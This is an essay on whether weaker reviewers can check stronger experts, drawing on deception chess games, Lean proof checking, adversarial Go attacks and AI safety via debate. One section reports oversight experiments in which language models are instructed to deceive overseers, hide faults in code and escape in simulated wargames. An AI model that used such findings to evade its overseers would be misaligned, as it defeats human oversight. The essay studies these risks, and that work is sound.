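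Miller and colleagues expected that honest advisers would struggle to prove their honesty, because the best move can look strange to a weak player and a liar can say anything an honest adviser can. But lying is also difficult. An obviously bad suggestion exposes the liar, and good suggestions made to win trust may leave the player in a position too strong for later bad advice to ruin.

In 2023, volunteers tried a version of this with human advisers. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which a player called Alex took advice from Zane and two others, Aphyer and Adam. Alex played at a US Chess Federation rating of about 800 to 900, and the advisers at about 1,500 to 1,600. Somebody else had drawn the roles at random and told the advisers privately. Zane was honest, while Aphyer and Adam were supposed to make Alex lose. The opponent was Komodo 12, a Chess.com computer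 player that Zane estimated at 1,200 to 1,300. If these estimates are right, Alex was about 400 points weaker than the computer and would have scored about 0.09 points per game on average without help.

Alex had three hours for the game and discussed it with all three advisers in a shared text chat. The liars began with good suggestions to earn trust. On move 17, Adam suggested pushing a pawn. The honest adviser didn't notice the computer's best reply, and Alex made his first serious mistake.

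On move 21, Alex had to choose between two squares for his queen. The honest adviser preferred the more aggressive one, and Aphyer secretly agreed. But Aphyer told Alex that the queen could get trapped there and that the suggestion was probably a plot. Alex believed this and played the quieter move. When the players checked the game with an engine, they found that the queen really could have been trapped. Aphyer's made-up warning had accidentally saved Alex from a move that might have lost the game.

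By move 30 the computer had made several mistakes. The honest adviser proposed a pawn sacrifice that would lead to a simpler and, in the adviser's view, winning position. The others found it suspicious, and Alex played something else, which also won. Afterwards, Zane wondered whether it would have been better to hold back correct moves that looked like tricks. Holding back such advice would be a bad habit in a real review, because advice that looks strange to non-experts may be what they need an expert for.

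During the last few moves, Adam admitted that he had been lying, and Alex won the game. Alex then thought there was a 70% chance that Aphyer was the honest adviser, but it was Zane. Adam, who had known from the start that it was one of those two, had become 90% sure it was Zane. He had seen the same discussion as Alex, and may have judged it better because he was a much stronger player or because lying himself helped him recognise the other liar.

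Alex had deliberately concentrated on the moves rather than on testing the advisers. He played only moves that at least one adviser had recommended, strongly favored moves that all three supported, and avoided positions that looked risky. He could tell he was playing better than usual, and he found it much easier to judge whether a move improved his position than to find the best one himself. This counts against step 3, since the advisers were around 700 points stronger than he was.

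However, Alex might not have won if the computer had played better. It gave away a pawn and a half in the opening and collapsed after move 25. Aphyer had planned to be honest for most of the game and betray Alex late, and thought 15 more moves would quite likely have been enough. Alex already trusted Aphyer so much that he once switched to Aphyer's alternative move without telling the others or waiting for their comments.

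### A beginner under time pressure

The second game had a wider gap in skill. Max, who was new to chess, took advice from one honest adviser, Conor, and two dishonest ones, Blake and Henri. All three had Chess.com ratings of about 1,900. The opponent was Komodo 10, whose official rating of 1,400 was probably too high. The time limit was again three hours.

Max had trouble with chess notation, which names each square by a letter and a number. On move 15 the advisers suggested one pawn move and he played another by mistake. Two moves later, Conor strongly recommended exchanging queens, but Max took the liars' advice and moved a knight. The computer then made a mistake, and Max got his knight into a position where it could capture a rook. Blake told him to take it. Conor insisted that this was a terrible blunder, because the computer was threatening Max's queen. Max was worried about the clock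 and took the rook at once. He lost his queen on the next move and was checkmated on move 34.

Afterwards Max said he was sure Blake had been lying. He may have become sure only after the blunder. If he was sure before, he followed a move suggested by someone he was sure was lying because he felt he had no time to work out an alternative. He had more time than he thought, since the whole game took only a little over two of the three hours. Max hadn't realised there were two liars, but when the organiser told him, he correctly named Henri as the other with 90% confidence.

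In both games, the player judged either the advisers or the moves well, but not both. Alex chose good moves while trusting the wrong person, whereas Max identified the liars but lost by following advice from one of them. A regulator who correctly suspects a company's expert could still follow that expert's advice, as Max did, if nobody has given the regulator a usable alternative.

The organiser noticed that the advisers in the second game could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with Max, so they had to rely on general principles. Conor found it harder to show that his principles were the right ones to apply, because a liar can usually find some general principle that supports a bad move.

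People who read about the game disagreed over whether Max's trouble with notation had spoiled the experiment. One reader argued that the experiment should measure this kind of trouble, because people who take advice from experts do get confused about basic things, and a good adviser has to anticipate it. Honest advisers could have stopped to teach Max the notation, and if they felt that he wouldn't trust them enough to agree, that would have been a useful finding. Another reader replied that someone who keeps playing the wrong move by accident would lose even if every adviser were honest, so the loss isn't evidence about deception. Both readers are right, but they are answering different questions. To separate the effect of lying from the effect of confusion, the organisers would have needed some games in which Max had three honest advisers.

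Two games are very little evidence. The players, advisers and opponents were all different, each side won once, and nobody measured how Alex or Max would have done without advisers. The games are more useful as examples of how advice can go wrong than as evidence of how often it does.

### Written arguments about a single move

In November 2023, a chess player called Richard Willis tried a quicker test. He published two positions and, for each, wrote arguments by two imaginary AI advisers, one truthful and one deceptive, who recommended different moves. The reader makes only a single decision, so they can't judge the advisers by how earlier advice turned out, as they could over a whole game. Willis meant the positions for players with a Chess.com rating below about 1,700.

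In the first position, readers could only read the debate. One player, who estimated their own rating at about 1,450, spent more than 20 minutes on it and at first favoured the truthful adviser. But the adviser's main line was too long for the player to check, and it left out a strong move that the player had spotted. The player concluded that the analysis seemed deceptive and chose the other move, even though they still agreed with the truthful adviser's recommendation. The adviser had overlooked the strong move. This wasn't a very good test, because the two moves were fairly close in quality and even a player rated 2,100 preferred the wrong one after a few minutes.

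The second position was a better test. A chess engine rated White ahead by the equivalent of two pawns after the truthful adviser's move, and behind by the same amount after the deceptive adviser's move. Readers could also question the advisers, and Willis wrote the answers for both. One reader asked detailed questions and bluffed, saying they would ignore both recommendations and asking each adviser to compare two other moves. That reader was finally 75% confident in the deceptive adviser and chose the losing move.

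The reader's questions missed the weak point in the deceptive adviser's case, which was a claim that Black could not safely make a certain capture. The reader accepted this claim without asking the truthful adviser about it. Willis thought that asking the truthful adviser about the deceptive adviser's main claims would have revealed the disagreement, though the reader would still have had to decide whom to believe. The reader later looked at the engine's analysis and still couldn't see why Black was winning after six moves by each side.

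Another reader, rated about 1,400, leaned towards the truthful adviser in both positions. This reader was suspicious of advisers who recommended drastic changes without considering all of the opponent's replies. This rule is sensible, but it could also have counted against the truthful adviser who missed the strong move. Too few people answered Willis's exercise to show which rule works best. The exercise does suggest that being able to ask questions helps only if the questioner finds the claim the argument depends on. Larger debate experiments outside chess have looked for ways to bring such claims out.

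### How much one move matters

Aphyer's plan was to give good advice for most of the game and bad advice at a critical moment. Whether this can work depends on how much a single move matters. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) studied the opposite case, in which a cheating player gets expert help on a few moves.

Keren had the chess engine Stockfish play against itself, with both sides weakened to a rating of 1,500. A full-strength copy, rated about 3,190, could occasionally choose a move for White. Without help, White scored 0.51 on average. Help on one randomly chosen move left the score practically unchanged, and help on five randomly chosen moves raised it only to 0.585.

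Well-timed help made much more difference. Under a simple rule, the helper stepped in the first time its move would improve White's expected score by about 0.2 compared with the moves White was likely to play. One such intervention raised the average score to 0.66. Under a better rule, the helper also estimated whether it would gain more by waiting for a later opportunity. One intervention then raised the score to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82. By the Elo formula, scoring 0.71 against an equal opponent is equivalent to playing about 155 points above one's rating. Each average comes from a million games, so chance has little effect on it.

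These results are for programs. Keren compared them with games between people of similar strength on the website Lichess and found that the people were worse at turning a good position into a win. Keren estimates that one well-timed move would bring a human player's average to about 0.63.

If one good move can help this much, a few bad ones at the right moments may be enough to lose. This is an inference, because Keren didn't test sabotage. A saboteur also has to persuade the player to make the bad move, whereas the weakened program always accepted the help. But if the inference is right, checking a random sample of an adviser's suggestions gives little protection. If an adviser makes 40 suggestions, two of them harmful, and the player has time to check ten, the chance that the sample contains neither harmful one is (30/40) × (29/39), or about 56%. It would be better to check the suggestions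 made when most is at stake, but recognising those moments is part of the skill that a weaker player lacks.

### Applying Elo ratings to oversight

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used the Elo formula to estimate how well a weaker AI model can oversee a stronger one. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get something past the other. From the results, they gave each model two ratings for each game, one as the overseer and one as the side trying to evade oversight, and compared these with the model's general rating from a public ranking of chatbots.

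Engels and colleagues propose that skill in a particular game depends on general ability in three stages. Below some minimum level, a model can't play the game, so small improvements in ability don't help. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line with general ability until the model plays as well as the game allows, after which further improvements don't help. The slopes and starting points can differ between the two sides. To predict the result for a given gap in general ability, they read the two game ratings off the fitted lines and put the difference into the Elo formula.

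A game that favours the overseer can therefore make up for some of the gap. If the evader is 400 points stronger in general, but the overseer's task is easier by the equivalent of 400 points, the two have equal ratings in the game and the overseer succeeds half the time.

Engels and colleagues also consider a chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. In the example, with two steps of 200 points, the overseer would be 200 points ahead in the game at each step and have a 76% chance of success. The chance that both steps succeed is 0.76², or about 58%, which is better than the 50% for a single step covering the whole gap. But if the game favours neither side, two steps give 0.24², or about 6%, compared with 9% for one. Adding intermediate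 reviewers helps only if the task favours them.

Engels and colleagues estimated the following chances of success for a 400-point gap in general rating, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player in a group by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
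| Backdoor Code | Notice that another model has hidden a fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. The other three are close to the 9% that the formula gives when neither side has an advantage. The chances fall further as the gap grows.

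The results for individual games are more encouraging for overseers than the table. More capable models were better at judging debates but no better at winning them as debaters. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were more likely to produce a hidden fault that worked, but their working faults were no harder to notice.

These experiments differ greatly from a human reviewing a company's claim. The players were language models from early 2025 or before, acting deceptively because they were instructed to. The hidden faults were simple and would often have been obvious to a person. The estimates for chains assume that each step is independent, although a mistake at one step could make another more likely at the next. The percentages shouldn't be taken as predictions about real reviews, but the work shows that the same expertise gap can matter more or less depending on the task.

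### Whether time and access can make up for skill

An outside reviewer may make up for having less skill with other advantages, such as plenty of time or access to the company's records. In chess, the stronger player can compensate for a difference in skill by giving odds, which means starting without one or more pieces. Odds games show how much an advantage other than skill helps against a stronger player, though they don't involve taking advice.

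In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, whose estimated rating was about 1,100, describes playing against Stockfish at full strength, with an estimated rating of 3,549. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives titotal an expected score of less than one point per million games. titotal won about 90% of the games when Stockfish started without its queen, about 50% when it started without both bishops, and about 2% when it started without a rook. The 50% figure is based on only a few games.

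titotal's method was to avoid risks and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count of piece values, a player facing an opponent without a queen starts with 39 points against 30, which is 30% more. If both sides exchange all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18, or 50% more. The engine also has fewer pieces left with which to set traps. The missing rook helped less because rooks usually come into play late, and by then Stockfish had often won back the difference.

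Stockfish doesn't take human weaknesses into account, but the volunteers behind another engine, Leela Chess Zero, have built versions that do. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman and a colleague explain in Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that these versions train on games in which Leela starts with fewer pieces against a program that imitates human play. Leela learns to look for moves that people tend to answer wrongly. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), an early version playing without its queen performed like a player rated 2,000 to 2,700, depending on how much time its opponents had. titotal would have had little chance against it in a fast game. By analogy, a company that knows what its reviewers usually overlook may be harder to check than a more skilled company that doesn't.

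More time helps the weaker side a great deal. When Leela started without its queen, Kaufman, at 78, usually lost to it in blitz, where each side has a few minutes for the whole game, but usually won in slower games. A comment attributed to him in the forum discussion *Does Leela Odds bots know to play in a different way* likens a grandmaster playing in about a minute to an international master playing blitz and a FIDE master taking perhaps a quarter of an hour. These titles usually go with ratings above 2,500, 2,400 and 2,300, so having fifteen minutes instead of one would make up for a gap of roughly 200 points. This comparison is too rough to extend to hours or weeks.

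Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public contest in which Leela started without its queen and its opponents started without a knight. Strong players could win $300 by coming out ahead over 30 consecutive games. In the first 300 or so games, with about three minutes a side, Leela scored over 86%. The organisers then allowed an extra second per move, which added over a minute because beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. Leela's performance fell by more than 100 rating points, although the players' growing experience may explain part of the fall. Even so, only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, came out ahead, with 20 points to 14.

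Experience with a particular opponent also helps. A grandmaster who lost his first five blitz games against Leela at queen odds pulled ahead after hundreds more, according to the same forum discussion. With a large enough advantage, even a near-beginner can win. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a collection of Lichess results, had played only about 15 ordinary games but beat Leela after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The commenter kept exchanging pieces until Leela had so few moves that checking each one was practical.

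An advantage is worth more to someone who knows how to use it. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near international master level, about 600 to a player rated 1,800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. If access to a company's records works the same way, it would help a competent outsider a lot but do little for someone who can't interpret them.

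### From the chessboard to a real review

A reviewer judging a company's claim has some advantages over Alex and Max. Max had to move before his time ran out, while a regulator can often take weeks over a difficult point or refuse approval until the company explains it better. If the company's expert and an outside expert disagree, the regulator can call in a third. The regulator can also ask for a simpler design, which, like exchanging pieces, leaves fewer places where a mistake could go unnoticed. These options cost money and delay useful products, so a reviewer can't use them on every point.

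In other ways the chess player is better off than the reviewer. Alex and Max could see the whole board, but a reviewer may see only what the company chooses to show. A chess player also finds out quickly whether advice was good. The computer took Max's queen one move after his mistake, and the grandmaster who kept playing Leela could learn from hundreds of finished games. A reviewer who approves an insecure product may not find out for years, or ever if an attacker breaks in unnoticed.

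## Finding a flaw, checking a flaw and proving there is none

Anyone can see that a product is insecure by watching an attack on it succeed. Suppose a researcher tells a legislator that she can take over an insulin pump by radio. The legislator knows nothing about radio protocols, but can buy a new pump, put a glass under its tube and see whether the researcher can make it pump from across the room. The researcher may have needed months and a rare skill to find the attack, but the legislator can check it in an afternoon, taking some care to confirm that the pump has its normal settings and that the researcher hasn't tampered with it.

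The pump's maker cannot give an equivalent demonstration that the pump is secure because, as Herley pointed out, a later attack may always succeed. A non-expert can therefore often show that a security claim is false, but seldom that it is true. The same applies to a safety claim that rules out some harm altogether, but the rule of three can support a modest claim about how often a harm occurs.

### Flaws that nobody can demonstrate

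Checking a flaw is easy only if someone can show it working on the real system or a faithful copy. Two attacks in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) show how quickly the work of checking grows when no one can do this.

One attack targeted HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages meant to withstand quantum computers. According to Qtonic Quantum, a newsletter, HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that people can generate and test fresh HAWK-256 keys, which doesn't require judging the mathematics. For the next version, HAWK-512, the attack cut the estimated work from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸. That is still far too many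 to carry out, so a reviewer has to follow the analysis or trust someone who has. HAWK's designers withdrew it a day after the attack was published, but they had had the attack since June.

The other attack was on a weakened research version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, took about a week to develop the attack, and that two researchers then needed nearly a month of checking to become confident that it was correct.

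A claimed attack can also be wrong. In April 2024, Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum algorithm for a problem on which many new encryption methods depend. Nobody could test it, because no quantum computer was large enough. TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* recounts that experts took eight days to find the error. A legislator could not have found it. Software maintainers who receive false vulnerability reports written with AI have a milder version of this problem, because they can ask for a demonstration.

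### An amateur against a superhuman Go program

In a well-known case from the board game Go, a weaker program beat a stronger one by exploiting a flaw in its play. By 2022 the program KataGo played far better than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), trained another program solely to beat it. Their program was not good at Go in general, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo wrongly evaluated the ring as safe and did not defend it in time.

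Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an amateur one level below the top amateur rank, studied the method and then played KataGo without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games. Anyone who knows the rules of Go can confirm who won a game, so even people who could not have followed KataGo's play could see that a human could beat it.

The attacking program, not Pelrine, found the weakness by playing an enormous number of games against a copy of KataGo. Outside reviewers rarely have such free access to a company's product. Once the weakness was known, a person could learn to exploit it, just as the undergraduates in the earlier code review experiments could reuse an attack after seeing one example.

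Repairing the weakness was much harder than demonstrating it. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had trained it on positions containing the ring pattern, but a newly trained attacker beat that version in 91% of games. The researchers then alternated between training attackers and training KataGo against them for nine rounds, but a new attacker still won 81% of games. A program built on a different kind of neural network lost 78%. Some of the defences did stop the attacks they were designed for, so someone who tested those repaired programs only against the old attacks would have wrongly approved them.

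### Is evaluating easier than generating?

AI safety researchers have debated whether this asymmetry extends to judging work in general, because they may one day need to judge research by AI systems that are better researchers than they are. In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano argues that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. He bases this mainly on practical experience of research and development, where people routinely recognise good designs or arguments they could not have come up with. Alex's experience of judging chess moves partly supports this, although his comments in *Deception Chess* show that he doubted it would carry over to a larger gap in skill.

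John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, disagrees. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation in General* (2022), he accepts that checking is easier than solving when a short calculation can confirm a correct answer. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97. Other problems are easier to solve than to check. Writing a computer program that stops is trivial, yet Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

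Wentworth's example is the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It cools the air in front of it but blows some of the room's air outdoors, and warm air leaks into the house to replace it. Buyers feel the cold air and leave good reviews, so Wentworth argues that they have failed to evaluate a simple product they use every day. Christiano replied that the efficiency loss was modest and that buyers could reasonably prefer a cheaper, simpler machine.

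Measuring the temperature in the next room is no harder than reading the air conditioner's instructions, but a buyer who hasn't heard about the leak has no reason to do it. Wentworth's case is therefore strongest when the evaluator has to discover what could be wrong, and Christiano's is strongest when the results are visible or someone else is pointing out problems.

Turing's result also depends on the evaluator having to accept any program, but a reviewer can set rules for which programs to accept. If the rules allow only programs whose loops run a fixed number of times, every permitted program stops, and checking that a program follows the rules is easy. More generally, a reviewer can require the maker, who ought to know why the product works, to supply the reasons in a form that is easy to check.

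### What a proof checker checks

Mathematicians have taken this idea furthest with machine-checked proofs, which are written so that a small, trusted program can verify every step. Such a proof can establish a claim about infinitely many cases for someone who cannot follow the argument.

In Lean, a programming language for such proofs, the author first writes out the statement to be proved, and every term in it must have an exact definition. The author, who may be an AI model, then supplies the argument, which Lean expands into a chain of elementary steps. Finally, a program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps by a fixed set of rules. It rejects the proof if any step fails, regardless of the author's reputation or persuasiveness.

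On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and its 17 million lines of Lean were far more than anyone could read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same result, and none of them needed to understand the proof to do so.

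Step 3 of the argument against non-expert review is therefore false for such claims. The person running the check may be much less skilled than the author, but someone still has to make sure the checker is sound and the theorem means what people think it means.

### Whether it is the right theorem

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example of a statement that looks right but is wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that, for positive whole numbers, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The guide writes this in two lines of Lean using the symbol for the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. This makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, but would reject any attempted proof.

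A Lean expert with mathematical training would notice this mistake at a glance, but long definitions are harder to check. One AI-written proof is of a theorem that classifies the basic building blocks of finite symmetry groups, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem means. Xena had not met anybody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual of these groups. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code did so, but a reader who saw only that it passed could easily have assumed it.

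The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case. Experts had already vetted its statement in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Nobody has an equally well-vetted definition of a secure insulin pump. A specification, the exact statement of what a system is supposed to do, has to list what an attacker can do and what must never happen. If it leaves something out, the pump can be insecure even when the proof is correct.

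### Whether the checker is sound

The kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was bogus, but Lean accepted it. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, traced this to a missing check in the kernel (*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, 2026). Without that check, someone could have proved anything. The developers wrote a fix within an hour of the report.

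A version of nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently, also accepted the disproof. It had a different bug from the official kernel, and the disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar could not rule out that the AI model had seen a recent report of the bug in nanoda. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug because its authors had copied that part of the design. Like the extra keys in the password example, extra checkers add much less protection if one attack can defeat them all.

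Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche and a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Leonardo de Moura (2026) describes what must still be trusted, including the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program and the consistency of the set theory used in the proof. A second version, written in another programming language, guards against a fault in that compiler. For the Riemann hypothesis, the communities ran both versions and several other checkers. The risk that all of them are wrong about that theorem is tiny compared with the risk that a commercial product's specification omits something.

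### Whether the proof matches the system

KRACK, an attack on Wi-Fi that Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published in 2017, shows that a specification can be incomplete. When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new encryption key. Researchers had proved in 2005 that this exchange keeps the key secret and confirms that both sides know the network's password. Both results were correct, and KRACK did not contradict them.

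The phone starts using the key after it receives the third message. If the access point gets no reply, it sends the third message again, in case the first copy was lost. An attacker within radio range can block the reply to trigger this. The phone then installs the same key a second time and resets the counter that it uses to vary the encryption from one packet to the next. It therefore encrypts new packets with a stream of digits, k, that it has already used. If the two messages are m₁ and m₂, the attacker records c₁ = m₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = m₂ ⊕ k, where ⊕ means adding binary digits without carrying. Combining them gives

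c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂,

because the two copies of k cancel out. An attacker who can guess one message now knows the other, without ever learning the key.

The proof had not covered when a device should install the key, or how often. While reading an implementation, Vanhoef wondered what would happen if the program called the key-installation function twice. A reviewer who knew little cryptography could have asked the same question. It took an expert to work out that the result would be disastrous, but Vanhoef could then show the attack to anyone in a video.

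Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for this kind of gap systematically in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They found 16 bugs in three systems that coordinate many computers and have machine-checked proofs. Eleven were in the code connecting the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. But they also looked specifically for errors in the coordination methods that the proofs covered, and found none. The proofs had removed these errors, which are among the hardest to find by testing, and left reviewers a much smaller area to search.

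### The lattice results of November 2026

A proof about an attack can be misread as easily as a proof about a defence. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects data with problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (News, 2026) reports that Anthropic also published machine-checked proofs of the results. The most important paper described a faster quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Many browsers and messaging apps already use ML-KEM.

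The proofs concerned how the algorithm's running time grows. In these standards the lattice consists of k blocks, each of size n. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that when k is fixed, the running time grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n. (CIRG is the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers.) If C stands for that multiple, the number of steps is about

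n^(C × log₂ n) = 2^(C × (log₂ n)²).

Going from n = 256 to n = 1,024 raises (log₂ n)² from 64 to 100, so the exponent grows by little more than half. For an attack that takes an exponential amount of computation in n, the exponent would quadruple. With large enough blocks, the new algorithm therefore needs less computation, whatever the value of C.

However, the standards keep n at 256 and gain security by increasing k, which makes C larger. At n = 256 the attack needs about 2^(64 × C) operations, which would exceed 2¹⁰⁰⁰ even if C were only 16. CIRG optimised the attack with the help of AI models and estimated that, even for the smallest versions of the standards, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still far beyond practical reach. The theorem about growth does not show whether the attack is practical, because that depends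 on the sizes that engineers chose and on factors that the theorem leaves out.

CIRG concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards and that organisations should keep moving to them. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026), of the security firm Trail of Bits, advised existing users to do nothing for now, because a hurried change was more likely to cause a security hole than the attack was. On December 3, the US standards agency NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

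These are judgements about one attack. CIRG expected others to improve it soon but did not know whether the improvements would matter at practical sizes. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic had tried and failed to extend the attack to systems in use, but said the results lowered its long-term confidence in this type of lattice. Most of the evidence that any cipher is secure comes from a long record of serious attacks that failed. CIRG also asked AI companies to publish what they had tried, how hard they had tried and which systems had withstood the attempts.

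A bank manager could have run Lean on Anthropic's proofs and still learned nothing about whether the bank's data was safe. To judge that, the manager needed the panel's estimate and had to decide whether to trust the panel. The public has even less to go on for other discoveries. On December 2, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some cryptography now in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The findings remain unpublished.

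### Checking a claim by asking questions

Sometimes a weak checker can confirm a strong expert's claim without reading a complete proof. Suppose two balls look identical to a colour-blind person, but a friend says they have different colours. The colour-blind person hides the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. The friend can always tell if the colours differ, but otherwise has to guess, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row.

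Computer scientists call this an interactive proof and have studied such proofs since the 1980s, usually assuming that the checker makes no mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops that assumption. It considers a person questioning an AI model that may be far more capable than they are and may be trying to mislead them. The person cannot see how the model works, so they aim for what the paper calls verifiability without transparency. They accept the model's claim after enough checks have passed, and reject it if a check fails or time runs out.

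This works well for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the model's output for the product of two n-by-n matrices, A and B, is C. Redoing the calculation by the school method takes n³ multiplications. The checker can instead pick a column r of random zeros and ones and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. This takes about 3n² multiplications, or three million rather than a billion when n is 1,000. Suppose the entry in row i and column j of C is wrong. Whatever the other digits of r are, changing the j-th digit from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results in row i, so at most one of those two digits can hide the error. Each round therefore catches a wrong answer at least half the time, and five rounds, each with a new random r, leave at most a 1 in 32 chance of missing it.

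Zhang and colleagues prove that a person can keep the chance of ever accepting a false claim below a chosen level, however cleverly the model answers, given reliable limits on how often a false claim can pass a check and how often the person makes a mistake. But extra rounds also make the person more likely to reject a true claim by accident. If the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly in 95% of rounds, the guaranteed chance that a true claim survives is 0.95⁵, or 77%, for five rounds and only 60% for ten. Breaking a review into smaller checks helps if each check becomes easy enough to offset the added risk. The proof does not establish how reliable people are. The simulations used AI models on both sides, and the answers that passed questioning were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others.

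The method also needs questions that are likely to expose an error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser checking that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks only one, checking one requirement at random finds the problem 1% of the time. It would take 299 such checks to have a 95% chance of finding it, so the organiser would do better to check all 100. The matrix check is more powerful because an error anywhere in a column has a good chance of affecting the comparison.

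Security reviewers can ask a company about a randomly chosen part of its system, but nobody can guarantee a minimum chance that the answer will expose a flaw. The flaw may lie in how two parts interact or, as with KRACK, in something the specification didn't cover.

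## Letting experts argue before a non-expert judge

A reviewer who doesn't know which question would expose a flaw can bring in someone who does. Suppose an insulin pump's maker tells a regulator that only a paired handset can change the dose. A rival engineer replies that the pump also accepts commands during pairing, and cites the page of the technical manual that says so. The regulator might never have found that page alone, but can now read it.

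Courts have long relied on this idea, and AI safety researchers have turned it into a formal procedure.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for two AI systems and a human judge.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
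4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from covering for the other.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which the judge prefers because it is warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge's favourite changes with each new statement, so the debate should continue until one debater has nothing left to say that might change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels sure before then.

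A debate can be short even when the full argument is very long. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2²⁰ (about a million). She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong, and her opponent Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and they continue until, after 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number. The judge has checked 20 additions and whether one number is prime, instead of testing about a million numbers.

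The method works only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. In their first test, the judge was a simple program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing them. However, the debaters couldn't lie about the pixels, and the test didn't involve a human judge.

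Experimenters test whether a rival expert makes a difference by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single expert advises the judge. They usually assign this expert the wrong answer half the time. A regulator who hears only from a company's own engineers is in much the same position as the judge, except that the engineers will always argue that the product is safe.

### Judges who could not read the text

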